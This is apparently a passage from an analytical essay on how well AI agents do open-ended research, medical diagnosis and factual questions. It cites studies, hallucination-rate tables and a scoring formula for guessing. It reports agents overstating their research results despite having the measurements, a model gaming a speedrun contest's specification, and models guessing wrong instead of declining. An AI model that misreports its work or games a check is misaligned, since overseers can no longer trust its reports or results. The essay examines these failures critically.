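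The comparison is a demanding one for the models, because researchers publish the ideas that worked. A typical researcher with the same budget might not have matched that method either. The write-ups are more worrying than the scores. The article, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", reports that the agents overstated their results even though they had the measurements.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided the problem of prior knowledge by using questions from unpublished research, but they used only two, which is a very small sample. The original researchers judged the agents' papers. They knew the subject far better than an ordinary reviewer, though they may have favoured their own approach. The agents did all the engineering, but the judges rejected both papers. A second model in different software failed in the same ways.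 *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the study's co-authors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes the results harder to explain away.

The software around a model can also limit its performance. The same article describes a puzzle test, ARC, whose official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. Letting the model keep its reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. So an agent's failure doesn't necessarily show a fixed limit of the model.

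Models do better at research when the goal is to improve a number that a computer can measure. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

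The forum post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, such as cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Fable introduced new ideas. But the "specification gaming" in the title means meeting the letter of a test while defeating its purpose, so somebody needs to check how the model got its result, even when that result is measured.

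### Diagnoses and guesses

Medicine combines a checkable answer with a high price for false confidence. Microsoft's study, which appeared in Science in October 2026, gave simulated cases to generalist physicians and to MAI-DxO, a system that has language models work through a case like a panel of doctors. Both could ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the percentages of correct diagnoses were:

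| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83 | 36 |
| More typical emergency cases | 80 | 47 |

The physicians could use reference materials on the hard cases. This answers an objection to an earlier version of the study, in which physicians averaged 20% without them. Polished writing can't explain the gap, because each diagnosis is either right or wrong. The physicians were generalists, though, and specialists would probably have done better in their own fields. Real patients also include people with nothing seriously wrong, and a system that excels at diagnosing rare diseases might order too many tests for these people.

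An accuracy of 83% leaves 17 wrong diagnoses in every hundred, and a doctor using the system would want to know which ones to doubt. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this for factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model can't answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

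The rates below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, from October and November 2026. The other columns show what the rates would mean for a user if every model knew the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, which isn't their real accuracy.

| Model | Rate | Wrong answers | Declined | Share of its answers that are wrong |
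|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 | 3% |

If the two models had equal knowledge, Astra's answers would be wrong about ten times as often as Argon's. The firm ran the models at different effort settings, so the comparison isn't exact. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges from his own use of the model that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations. That may be right for Fable, but it doesn't hold for every leading model.

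Kalai and colleagues offered an explanation for guessing in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs m points. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

p > m / (1 + m)

If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. Factual answers are easy to check, so whether a model guesses depends on what training rewards as well as on whether its answers can be checked.

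### Do checkable answers explain the difference?

Automatic checking and the ability to run code explain a good deal. Confident prose has no effect on a program that checks answers, and an agent that can run its own code can find and fix mistakes before anyone sees them. The pattern in Epoch's tasks and the new theorems both fit this explanation. The best evidence is the control in Wen's experiment, because the task stayed the same and only the reward changed.

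But an available check isn't enough. In the programming task, the reward was a mechanical check, yet it still produced convincing wrong programs because two simple tests covered too little of what a correct program must do. The test of inventing a training method also had a measurable outcome, but each trial required an expensive experiment, and the result showed whether an idea worked but didn't suggest a better one.

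A check is not always necessary, either. Some of the few projects that agents completed in 2025 were logos and sound effects, which have no correct answer. Pleasing a careful judge is much of the job in such work, so polish and competence are hard to tell apart. In research, work can easily be polished without being competent. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and simple, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. A hurried reader can recognise a lovely explanation, but recognising a likely one often requires repeating some of the work.

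Tasks with checkable answers also tend to have clear instructions and plenty of examples to train on, so comparing coding with research design can't show which of these matters most. A better test would have two groups judge the same work. One group would have ten minutes, and the other would have experts and no time limit. The difference between their approval rates would measure how far the work's polish exceeds its competence. The hundred or so freelance projects that Fable 5.2 passed would be a good place to start.
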